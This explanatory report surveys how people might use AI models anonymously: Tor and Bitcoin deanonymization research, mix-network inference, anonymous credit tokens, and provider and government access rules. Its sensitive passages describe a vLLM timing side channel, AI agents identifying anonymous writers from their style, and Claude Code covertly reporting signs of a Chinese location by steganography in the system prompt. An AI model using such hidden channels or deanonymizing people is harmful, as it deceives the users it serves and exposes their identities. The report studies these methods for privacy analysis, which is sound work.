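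Hong and colleagues later built a program that compares 200,000 connections entering Tor with 200,000 leaving it, about 15 times as fast as its predecessor. They then simulated an attacker whose relays carry about 1% of Tor's bandwidth. In ten minutes, the attacker would see 13,889 connections going in and 36,300 coming out, but only 352 would be seen at both ends. That is one true pair in every 1.4 million possible pairs. The program's area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect method, was 0.96 in the usual laboratory test, where every connection has a match, and 0.53 under the simulated conditions. Hong and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to large-scale correlation is now the shortage of true pairs rather than computing power.

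Few observers can see both ends of many connections, and an observer that does must still match the two ends correctly. The simulated relay operator saw both ends of 0.024% of connections, the best-placed network operator 2.9%, and the Amsterdam Internet Exchange, where many networks swap traffic, 12.9%.

These figures apply to attempts to identify Tor users in bulk. Identifying the sender of a prompt is much easier for an investigator who already suspects five people. If the investigator can record those five home connections, and the AI provider records when packets reach its server, there are very few pairs to compare. These conditions are closer to the test in which DeepCorr reached 96%.

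Disguising the size and timing of packets makes matching harder. When Nasr and colleagues tested DeepCorr on traffic disguised this way, it found only about 10% of the true pairs. However, they had trained it on just 400 connections and expected a real attacker to do better. The disguise slows connections and uses more bandwidth, and Tor's public relays did not use it.

### Bitcoin over Tor

Bitcoin's developers used to recommend Tor or a VPN to people who wanted to hide where their payments came from. Biryukov and Pustogarov (2014) showed in *Bitcoin over Tor isn't a good idea* that combining Bitcoin with Tor created new ways to link users.

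The first attack exploited bitcoin's protection against abuse, in which a node banned an IP address for 24 hours after receiving bad data from it. Many Tor users share each exit's address, so an attacker could send bad data through an exit and get everyone who used it banned. Doing this with every exit and every honest node would leave Tor users able to reach the bitcoin network only through the attacker's own exits or nodes. The attacker could then tell which payments came from the same user, even if the user had a new bitcoin address for each one. Biryukov and Pustogarov estimated that this would take 1–3% of Tor's exit capacity and 1,000 to 1,500 bitcoin nodes, for less than $2,500 a month. They tested the banning step by getting about 7,500 nodes to ban an exit they ran.

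The second attack worked like a website's cookie. Every node keeps a list of other nodes' addresses and shares it on request. An attacker's node could send a user a unique set of fake addresses and recognise the user later by asking for the list. If the user paid over Tor and later connected directly, the attacker could tie those payments to the user's home IP address. In a test on the researchers' own computer, 36 of 100 fake addresses remained after ten sessions over eight hours, which was enough to recognise the computer.

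The first attack would be much harder now. Some bitcoin nodes run as onion services, which Tor users can reach without an exit. In 2014, only about 40 of these were online, few enough for an attacker to block them too. By 2025, 64% of bitcoin nodes used Tor, according to *Bitcoin Under Stress* (2026), so banning the exits would probably cut users off from much less of the network.

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software, also added a "private broadcast" option in version 31.0. It sends each transaction over a separate connection through Tor or a similar network, so the receiving nodes can't see the sender's IP address or link two payments by their connection. The software's ordinary wallet commands don't use this option. In June 2026, Bitcoin Core (2026) warned that a bug in the option could reveal the user's IP address. If a hostile node broke off the encrypted handshake at the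 start of a connection, the software could retry without Tor. Version 31.1 fixed the bug.

None of these changes affects the public ledger, which can identify people even when Tor has hidden their IP addresses. *Deanonymizing Tor hidden service users through Bitcoin transactions analysis* (2018) describes a search of old transactions for payments to websites reachable only through Tor. The researchers compared the paying addresses with ones that people had posted on Twitter and a bitcoin forum, and linked many of those people to services including WikiLeaks, Silk Road and The Pirate Bay. A customer who pays an AI company over Tor from an address they have also posted under their own name risks being identified in the same way.

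### Running a model behind a mix network

Liao (2025), in *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference*, proposes a system called funion that would put a mix network between users and the computers that run a model. Users never connect to those computers directly. Instead, they leave their prompts in storage and pick up the answers later:

1. The user's software encrypts the prompt and uploads it to a storage server.
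2. It sends a compute server one key for reading the prompt and another for storing the answer.
3. The compute server fetches the prompt.
4. It runs the model, waits for the next step on a public timetable, and stores the answer on a different storage server. The wait keeps an observer from guessing what kind of prompt it was from how long the model took.
5. The user's software collects the answer.

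Each step is a round trip through the mix network, and looks the same from outside as the cover traffic. The relays draw their delays from an exponential distribution, which has the property

P(X > t + s | X > t) = P(X > s)

This means a message that has already waited t seconds is as likely to wait another s seconds as one that has just arrived. An observer who sees a message leave therefore can't assume it was the one that arrived first.

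Each round trip includes nine of these delays, averaging 0.2 seconds each, so five round trips add 9 seconds. Liao estimates that a 200-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take 13 seconds instead of about 4. A 2,000-token answer would take about 48 seconds instead of 39. That may be acceptable for a single question, but an AI agent that made 100 requests one after another would wait an extra 15 minutes. Each user's cover traffic would also total about 6.7 GB a day, even if they asked nothing.

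These are calculations from published figures, as Liao has not built the system. Whoever runs the model would also have to cooperate, so the system suits open-weight models, which anyone can host, better than Claude or ChatGPT. The compute server can read every prompt, which Liao sees as a possible benefit because operators could check prompts for misuse without knowing who sent them.

### Logins, devices and what people write

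A user who changes their IP address still has the same account, and their device may still be recognisable. Pham and colleagues list device fingerprints among the things that can identify a chatbot user. A device fingerprint is a combination of details, such as browser version, screen size and installed fonts, that few other devices share.

Prompts can also identify people, even without a name in them. Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their research. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web search the details of 33 of these scientists who had talked about their past work. It named nine correctly, got two wrong and gave no answer for the other 22. The team checked the matches by hand and could not be certain of them. In another experiment,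 the agent identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News from profiles with the names and links removed. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide. The searches cost $1 to $4 per person.

Newer models can recognise some people by their style alone. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes her own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of an unpublished 125-word passage. It did so again on a friend's computer and through the API, so it wasn't relying on her account. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers, a Semafor reporter, got the same result as Piper with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the model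 may have seen the book in training. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. Claude Fable 5.2 received one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. It correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it reported confidence of 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time.

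As in Piper's case, success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers, and it was right on fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know. Desai and colleagues also found that having an AI rewrite a text only partly protected its author.

A model working from memory is therefore a threat to academics, journalists and prolific posters, but not yet to most private customers. However, a provider could also compare an anonymous prompt with prompts from customers whose names it knows. Lermen and colleagues matched online profiles in a similar way. In their most successful test, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they made were correct. Prompts may be harder to match, since a request to fix ten lines of code has little personal style, though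 a pasted draft of a letter may have plenty. Pham and colleagues point out that outside researchers lack a good collection of real conversations to test this on.

### Timing inside the server

AI servers often save their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts with the same words, so the second answer begins sooner. In vLLM, an open-source program for running models, this allowed one user to test guesses about what another had written. The attacker sent a guess and timed how long the answer took to begin. A quick start suggested that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

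OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports a test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The test measured AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen match starts faster than a randomly chosen non-match, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC was 0.571 when one token matched and 0.99 when eight did. vLLM's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-46570, in version 0.9.0. OSV rates it as low severity. An attacker had to share a server with the victim and guess the opening words of the victim's prompt, and would learn only that someone had sent them. That could still expose a person if the guess included their name.

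The company running the server can measure much more than another user can. On an Ethereum research forum, omarespejel, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *ZK API Usage Credits* that a provider could group anonymous requests by the length of their answers, how soon the answers start and how fast the model produces them. Over many requests, these groups might show which ones came from the same user, even if the payments and network addresses did not. omarespejel cited the vLLM flaw as evidence, but that flaw let one user test guesses about another's text, which a provider can usually read already. For a provider that can read the text, the subject and wording of the prompts are likely to be better clues than the timing.

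## Prepaid credits that cannot be linked to their buyer

A customer who hides their payment and IP address usually still has an API key, which lets the provider link all their requests. Paying separately for each request replaces the key with a wallet address. Cryptographers have designed a system in which the customer pays once and receives credits that prove only that somebody has paid. The provider can check that a credit is genuine and unspent, but it can't tell who bought it or which other requests came from the same buyer.

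These credits don't require cryptocurrency. The seller can know the buyer's name, card number and billing address, because the cryptography breaks the link between the buyer and the credits' later use. A provider could sell $20 of credits to a named cardholder on Monday and be unable to tell on Thursday whether a request came from that cardholder or from another buyer. If someone instead pays bitcoin into an ordinary account, the provider may not know who paid, but it can link all the requests made from that account.

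### Tickets and change

The simplest designs use blind signatures, as ecash does. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique for language models. Customers log in, pay, have the provider sign a batch of disguised tokens, and log out. They later spend the tokens on requests without logging in. The signatures are partially blind, so the provider can read some of what it signs, such as an expiry date, but not the part that would let it recognise the token later. The scheme has one mode for API customers and another for subscribers.

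Single-use tokens are awkward when one request costs fifty times as much as another, and they take up bandwidth. According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte, so a request priced at 50 tokens would need 25 KB of them. Cloudflare, which shields websites from abusive traffic, also objects that a website can't cancel blind-signed tokens once a user has them. The website can refuse one bad request, but the user still has the rest of the batch.

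Anonymous Credit Tokens deal with both problems by giving change. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe a customer who buys 1,000 API credits and makes a request that costs 50:

1. The customer's software picks a random serial number, called a nullifier, and sends it to the provider in disguise.
2. The provider takes the payment and signs a token that combines the disguised nullifier with the number 1,000.
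3. To make the request, the software reveals the nullifier and the price, 50. It also sends a disguised replacement token, with a new nullifier, for the credits that are left.
4. The provider makes sure that nobody has used the first nullifier before, and records it.
5. The provider signs the replacement token, which is worth 950 credits, without learning that number.

The provider needs assurance that the customer hasn't inflated the replacement's value. The software provides this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The proof shows that the customer has a genuine token with this nullifier, and that the replacement is worth exactly 50 credits less and not less than zero. Without the check for a negative balance, a customer with 20 credits who spent 50 would end up with an enormous balance instead of −30, because the system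 works with remainders, as in the ecash example. To prove that the balance isn't negative, the software writes it in binary, disguises each digit separately and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. Ten digits cover balances up to 1,023 and make the proof 1,728 bytes long, and each extra digit adds 128 bytes.

A provider often doesn't know the price of an AI answer until the model has finished. If it asks for 50 credits in advance and the answer uses 20, it can return the other 30 in the replacement token.

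The provider still learns the price of each request, when it arrived and the IP address it came from. It also attaches a label to each token, perhaps for the month of issue, which the customer must reveal when spending. Replacement tokens carry the same label. If a provider gave every customer a different label, it could link all of a customer's requests to their purchase, so Schlesinger and Katz require providers to use the same label for everyone in a given period or service.

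A companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), lists access to AI models as one use. Only the company that sells the credits can accept them, because checking a token requires the secret signing key. A customer has to wait for their change before spending again. That stops two people from using copies of one token at the same time, but an AI agent that sends ten requests at once would need ten separate tokens.

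Engineers at Google and Cloudflare have promoted the design, and Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* lets the public try it. In February 2026, both documents were individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic still attach API credits to accounts.

### A deposit that punishes double spending

Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin (2026) start from a deposit that the provider doesn't hold. Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, and they published the proposal, *ZK API Usage Credits*, on an Ethereum research forum. In one of their examples, a user deposits 100 USDC and makes 500 requests to a hosted model. The money goes into a smart contract, a program on Ethereum's ledger that holds funds and releases them under fixed rules. The system then works like this:

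1. The user's software picks a secret key k and sends its hash to the contract with the deposit D. The contract adds the hash to a public list.
2. The software numbers the user's requests 0, 1, 2 and so on. This number is the ticket index, i.
3. With each prompt, the software sends a zero-knowledge proof that the user's hash is somewhere on the list and that the user has enough money left. The proof doesn't reveal which hash it is, how much is left or the ticket index.
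4. It also sends a nullifier calculated from k and i, so the server can notice if someone uses a ticket twice.
5. The server answers the prompt and signs a refund for the difference between the maximum price and the actual cost.

The proof that the user has enough money, called the proof of solvency, shows that

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

where C is the most that one request can cost and R is the total of the user's refunds so far. The left side is what the user would owe if every request up to and including this one cost the maximum. Suppose the deposit is $10 and the maximum is $1. Without refunds, the user could make ten requests. If each request really costs 10 cents, the server refunds 90 cents every time, and the user can make 91. They then have 90 cents left, which isn't enough to start another request.

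A provider that runs a single list of used nullifiers could simply reject a ticket the second time. Crapis and Buterin add a penalty by having the software calculate a point on a straight line for every request:

y = k + a × x

The software gets x by hashing the prompt, and the slope a by hashing k and the ticket index together. The server receives x and y but not k or a.

Suppose the secret k is 7 and the slope for this ticket is 3. A prompt whose hash is 2 gives y = 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. The server then has one point, (2, 13), and many lines pass through it, so the secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, 1 with a slope of 6, or 11 with a slope of 1. If the user spends the same ticket on another prompt, whose hash is 5, the result is y = 7 + 3 × 5 = 22. Both requests carry the same nullifier, which shows that the two points lie on one line. The server can then compute the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 −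 2) = 3, and the secret, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

Anyone who can present the secret to the contract may take the deposit. The user also loses their past anonymity, because the server can use k to recalculate the nullifiers of all their earlier tickets and find those requests in its logs. Honest users are safe because every ticket has a different slope, so their points never lie on the same line. Resending the same prompt with the same ticket gives the same point and reveals nothing new. But if a faulty program reused a ticket for an edited prompt, its user would lose the deposit just as a cheat would.

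The penalty may also give users a way to avoid paying. A forum commenter imagined a server that collects its money after every ten requests. A user could make nine, reveal their own secret and try to claim the deposit before the server does. Another participant suggested locking forfeited deposits for a while to give the server time to submit its claims.

Crapis and Buterin also propose a second deposit, the policy stake, to penalize users who pay honestly but break the provider's rules, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon. The server can have the contract destroy this money but can't keep it, so it has nothing to gain from false accusations. The contract records each case publicly, so outsiders can see how often a provider destroys stakes. However, the original post does not explain how the contract would find the right stake to destroy. The server gives it the nullifier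 of the offending request, but nullifiers are designed so that nobody can match them to a deposit.

Keeping every refund makes the proof longer, so a later version has the server add each refund to an encrypted running total. omarespejel, a former Hugging Face engineer, noticed that the server would recognise this total because it had signed the same one after the user's previous request. A simulation recovered each user's complete chain of requests. In the revised version, the software disguises the total differently each time.

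Developers working on Zeko, a rollup (a network that bundles transactions before recording them on another blockchain), have built a demonstration of most of the proposal but left out the rate limits and the penalty.

### Getting by without the model's provider

All three designs need a company that agrees to sell credits this way. That company may be a middleman with its own access to the models, so OpenAI and Anthropic do not need to cooperate.

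The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* is a working chat app of this kind. A user gets blind-signed tickets and exchanges one for a temporary API key at the start of each chat. The key works with OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models. The project can't match the tickets it signed to the keys it later gives out, and the model's provider sees a prompt from a temporary key with no customer's name attached. Messages within one chat share a key, so the provider can still link them to each other, and it can also read them.

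The project says users don't have to trust any part of the system it operates. A program called a verifier checks that the stations issuing keys follow the privacy rules. The verifier runs in a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. Users instead have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the app's published code, and the information that OpenRouter supplies to the verifier. The blind signature also doesn't hide users' IP addresses.

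Ken Liu and Erik Chi, the doctoral students who created the project, discussed its limits in a Brave podcast interview, *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. Liu said the system protects someone who asks where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto. Many people might ask that, and it is sensitive only if the provider knows who is asking. The system can't protect someone who uploads a CV and then starts a therapy session.

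A smaller open-source project, LLM-Tor, sells credits, signs blind tokens and accepts them over Tor, then forwards the prompts to a model. Demand seems modest. When Aquamarine Oak (2025), a user of the AI service Venice, used the company's feedback page to ask for blind-signed credits, the request received two comments and the status "Backlog".

ProxyGPT, built by Pham and colleagues, uses volunteers instead of a company to relay prompts. A volunteer installs a browser extension and logs in to ChatGPT or Claude with their own account. A user picks a volunteer from a list and sends an encrypted prompt over Tor. The extension decrypts it, types it into the chatbot's website and sends back the answer. To the provider, the question appears to come from the volunteer.

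Volunteers could save effort by inventing answers, so a central computer called the broker mixes test prompts in with the real ones. For some test prompts, the volunteer has to prove that the answer came from the chatbot. Another computer, called the notary, helps by certifying the encrypted connection without seeing the volunteer's login. A proof took 100 to 130 seconds on average. A volunteer who passes earns an ecash token, which they can spend on anonymous prompts of their own. Pham and colleagues advise against spending a token earned on ChatGPT at ChatGPT, because OpenAI could find out which accounts belong to volunteers and narrow its list of suspects to them.

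In a test with 30 short questions, an answer took 15.4 seconds on average, including about seven seconds to pass messages through Tor and the broker. The volunteers take most of the risk. They send strangers' prompts under their own names, and a provider can identify their accounts by sending a marked prompt through the system and seeing which account submits it. Volunteers can filter prompts with a small safety model, but it caught only about two-thirds of the unsafe ones in the team's tests.

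| Design | Who has to cooperate | What the user has to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially blind tokens | The provider | That the provider signs everyone's tokens with the same key | Research proposal |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens | The provider | That the provider gives change and uses shared labels | Draft standard and public demonstration |
| ZK API usage credits | A provider or middleman | The contract's code, and the server's figure for each refund | Proposal and partial demonstration |
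| Open Anonymity | OpenRouter, as a supplier of keys | The enclave, the app's code and OpenRouter | Working app |
| ProxyGPT | Volunteers with accounts | The broker and notary; the volunteer, who can read the prompt | Proof of concept |

Some readers of Crapis and Buterin's proposal doubted that anyone needs it. One called it "a solution in search of a problem" and argued that people who really want privacy will run a model on their own hardware, while large companies already trust Google or Microsoft with their data. Another participant, who had looked into buying the hardware, estimated that a machine able to run a leading model would cost around $50,000 and sit idle most of the time. A developer who sells AI access to cryptocurrency wallets objected that customers often want the seller to recognise them from one request to the next.

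### Clues in the deposit and the bill

Deposits on Ethereum are public, so anyone can see that an address has paid for private AI access before the user sends a request, and an exchange may know who owns the address. If the user sends requests within minutes of depositing, the server's operator can guess that they came from the newest depositor, especially when few others have paid. The commenter who raised this also mentioned the risk of a USDC freeze and suggested a system that hides the deposit itself.

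Buying credits by card keeps the purchase off any public ledger, but the provider then has a list of buyers with names and times. As with an ecash mint, the fewer customers there are, the easier it is to guess which of them made a request. The provider can also rule out anyone who bought credits after the request arrived.

Card sales are also a problem for the seller, because a cardholder can dispute a charge weeks later, when the credits may already be spent. If the credits are blind tokens, the seller can't cancel the unspent ones because it can't tell which tokens belong to that buyer. Bitcoin payments can't be reversed, so they suit a seller of unlinkable credits better than card payments do, even though the buyer's privacy doesn't depend on paying in Bitcoin.

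Billing can also let the server link requests that the cryptography keeps separate. A refund reveals exactly what an answer cost, which adds to the clues from length and timing that omarespejel warned about. The engineer suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, with limits such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and giving no refunds. A customer who needs 400 tokens would buy the 512 size and pay for 112 unused tokens, or 28% extra. omarespejel put the typical extra cost at 20–40%.

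Another participant expected it to be closer to 100 times the price. OpenRouter had required a budget of more than $5 to cover the longest possible answer, although the average request cost about a cent. Costs are especially hard to predict for reasoning models, which might use 100 tokens of thinking on one problem and 100,000 on the next. Neither participant's estimate comes from a measurement. The lower estimate is plausible for short translations or summaries, where the customer can guess the length, but much less so for open-ended research.

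Fixed prices also hide differences in answer length only from people who see just the bills. The company that runs the model generates the answers, so it can count the tokens whatever it charges.

The participant who doubted the 20–40% estimate also made a more modest argument for unlinkable credits. Even if a provider can connect 80% of someone's requests through their content and timing, the other 20%, perhaps on a different subject, remain separate, whereas an API key links all of them.

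### Disputed bills and banned customers

In Crapis and Buterin's design, the server decides how much to refund, and a customer who disputes the amount may have to reveal which requests were theirs. A dishonest server could therefore keep a little of every refund. omarespejel's fixed sizes would solve this part of the problem, because the customer knows the price beforehand and there is no refund.

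Fixed prices don't stop a provider from keeping a customer's unspent credits. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, a provider can accept a token worth 1,000 credits for a request that costs 50 and withhold the other 950. Schlesinger and Meunier acknowledge that the customer has no cryptographic remedy. They suggest that software could track which companies fail to give change, and a customer can limit the possible loss by buying credits in small amounts.

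Schlesinger and Meunier deliberately left this power in the design because it lets a provider cut off an abusive user without knowing who they are. If a request breaks the rules, the provider keeps the change, and the user loses their remaining credits. But the user can buy more, and even a provider that sells only to named cardholders can't refuse the sale, because it doesn't know which buyer sent the bad request. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), which covers a related system for automated visitors to websites, acknowledges that lists of banned users are incompatible with anonymous access.

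A financial penalty can partly replace a ban. If every new deposit includes a $100 policy stake, and the contract can find and destroy the stake behind each violation, ten violations cost a user $1,000. That would deter a merely curious user, but perhaps not a criminal group or a government. A stake high enough to deter them would keep out many ordinary customers.

Providers can still read each prompt and refuse to answer it, but they can no longer link a user's separate chats. One participant in the forum discussion gave the example of someone who asks about a local restaurant and later, in a separate chat, about overthrowing the Iranian government. With unlinkable credits, the provider can't use the first question to work out who asked the second. It also can't tell that twenty harmless-looking requests, each for one piece of a cyberattack, came from the same person.

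## Who may use a model under company rules and government orders

A provider that can't tell its customers apart can't ban any one of them, so the anonymity it can offer depends on whom it has to keep out. Providers set most of the rules about who may use a model, but the US Commerce Department added two in 2026. One barred every foreign national from two AI models for 18 days. The other requires licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

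| What the rule turns on | Rule | Set by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Lists of supported countries | Anthropic, OpenAI | Company policy |
| Ownership | Ban on firms controlled from unsupported regions | Anthropic | Company policy |
| Identity | Document and selfie checks for some users | Anthropic, OpenAI | Company policy |
| Capability | Stronger cybersecurity functions for vetted users only | Anthropic, OpenAI | Company policy |
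| Nationality | Order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Binding from 12 June 2026, withdrawn on 30 June |
| Headquarters and scale of computing | Licences for chips in certain data centres | US Commerce Department | Binding since 19 November 2026 |
| Risk of the model | Duties under the AI Act | European Union | Binding |
| Identity | Checks on foreign customers of cloud companies | US Commerce Department | Proposed in January 2024 |
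| Remote access | Remote Access Security Act | Members of Congress | Bill |
| Age | GUARD Act | US senators | Bill |

Customers who break a company's policy can lose their accounts, while a company that breaks an export rule can face heavy fines, and people who break one wilfully can go to prison. Providers therefore have good reason to exclude more people than the law requires.

### Company policy on location and ownership

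Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of the countries they serve, and Anthropic's omits both China and Russia. These lists are easy to apply to a person, who is in only one place at a time, but a company in Shanghai could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy access there.

Anthropic changed its terms to exclude such subsidiaries (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It refuses organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. If a Shanghai company owned 60% of a Singapore firm that wholly owned a London one, Anthropic would exclude both the Singapore and London firms. A 40% stake would fall below that threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude both firms if the Shanghai company controlled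 them in some other way, such as by appointing most of the directors.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also feared that these companies would copy its models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The legal argument concerns what a government could make a company do, so the rule applies equally to a military supplier and a video game studio.

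A revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it covers organisations that are incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and those controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. The 2025 announcement mentioned only companies as majority owners, but the new text also plainly covers a firm owned by a private investor in Beijing. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's changes as clarifications of existing rules.

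Payment details do little to help enforce an ownership rule. The London firm in the example would have a British bank card, phone number and IP address, none of which would identify its shareholders. Anthropic would have to look the firm up in a company register and then trace its owners through Singapore to Shanghai. Paying in Bitcoin would hide the firm's bank, but little that Anthropic could have used to find the owners.

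### Company policy on identity checks

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* tells individuals to have a passport, driving licence or national identity card ready, along with a phone for a live selfie. The company requires the physical document and refuses photocopies, student cards and digital licences. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

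An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the document and selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view the records when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the images itself or train its models on the data, but it will disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand. An investigator with a court order could therefore identify a verified user even if that user had paid in bitcoin and connected over Tor.

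Anthropic has described the checks in different ways. Its help page says users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a narrower account that company spokesperson Michael Aciman gave in June. He said the checks applied to a small subset of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave their owners a chance to appeal.

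By November, people who had paid for Claude for a year or more were reporting new requests for ID. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) adds two possible triggers for these requests: using Claude from an unsupported region and reselling access without permission. Anthropic had not said how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed, so outsiders couldn't tell how common the checks were.

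Some users say that Anthropic banned them because of their nationality, though its written policy doesn't mention nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country, who used Claude for work. Anthropic blocked his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Russians in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One published a letter in which Anthropic mentioned "a large number of signals" of policy violations but did not say what they were.

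Some holders of Chinese passports passed the check and kept their accounts. Another passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, the day the revised policy took effect.

These reports don't establish that Anthropic bans people for their nationality. People who lose an account are more likely to post about it than people who pass, and they can't see what else Anthropic knew. It might have combined the passport with old connections from Russia. But if Russian passports alone led to bans, Anthropic would be excluding people its policy allows. The policy depends on where someone is, but a passport shows citizenship, so a Russian in Auckland can't easily prove their location with a Russian document. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report.

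### A hidden location check in Claude Code

In spring 2026, Anthropic also looked for excluded users without telling them. Its coding tool, Claude Code, runs on the user's own computer. From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, the tool checked for signs that a user was in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

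The check applied to people who had set Claude Code to send its requests through an address other than Anthropic's own, as customers of resellers often do. The program checked that address's name and whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. It then used steganography, hiding the result in barely visible changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request). A developer who examined three versions of the program published a report confirming the mechanism, according to ifeng's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026).

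Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, called the feature an experiment from March 2026, meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect the company's models from distillation. Anthropic withdrew it after complaints on social media. On 8 July, a security platform run by China's industry ministry told developers to uninstall the affected versions of Claude Code or upgrade to one without the "backdoor". *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code.

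That reply does not address the complaint many users made. A provider may be entitled to exclude people in China and still owe its permitted users an explanation of what its software reports about them. An American working in Hangzhou for a month would have been ineligible while there, but a developer back in California whose laptop was still set to Shanghai time could have set off part of the check. Anthropic's check for Chinese users also used no billing information, so it would have worked the same way on someone whose reseller took bitcoin.

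### OpenAI's checks on customers and middlemen

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity verification for organisations that want to use its most advanced models and some other functions through the API. Someone from the organisation must provide a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This prevents a person who keeps getting banned from quickly verifying new accounts with the same passport.

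In February 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified people and companies fewer refusals. Models refuse some work that security professionals legitimately need, because many requests about software flaws could come from either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic similarly offered Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, to the public. Under such restrictions, ordinary customers can stay unverified if they accept a model that refuses more.

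OpenAI also estimates the age of ChatGPT users from how they use the service and applies stricter settings to people it thinks are under 18. Adults misjudged as minors can send Persona a selfie or ID to have the settings removed.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, such as model routers, which pass requests to models from several companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes that an app doesn't need approval merely because it uses a model in its own features, as a recipe app might use GPT-6.2 to suggest dinners.

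Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), from the Chinese business site, likens the policy to an amnesty for outlaws in its title and lists three conditions a middleman must meet for approval. The middleman must maintain safeguards equivalent to OpenAI's, investigate possible violations and act on them, and help enforce bans so that a user banned by one approved service can't move to another.

The last condition is hard to meet with the unlinkable credits that cryptographers have designed. The Open Anonymity Project, for example, gives each chat a temporary key from the router OpenRouter, and neither company is supposed to know which person is using it. A router could still cancel a key after a bad request, but it would have no name or lasting label to pass to other services. To enforce shared bans, it would need a way to recognise returning users.

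### Binding law: the order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

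US export law often treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A Canadian engineer in Seattle could therefore count as a foreign recipient. The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies selling to particular customers in China. It had never used one to bar every foreigner in the world from a product previously free of export controls.

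Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off American customers, saying it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice. The Canadian in Seattle would probably have had an American phone number, bank card and network address. Checking everyone's ID would have taken time. A driving licence wouldn't have shown whether someone was a foreign national, since American states issue them to foreign residents, and many Americans have no passport. Anthropic also had business customers who used the models in their own products, and it might not have known who used those products.

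The order would have affected someone paying in bitcoin the same way as someone paying by card, because it depended on nationality, which neither payment method reveals.

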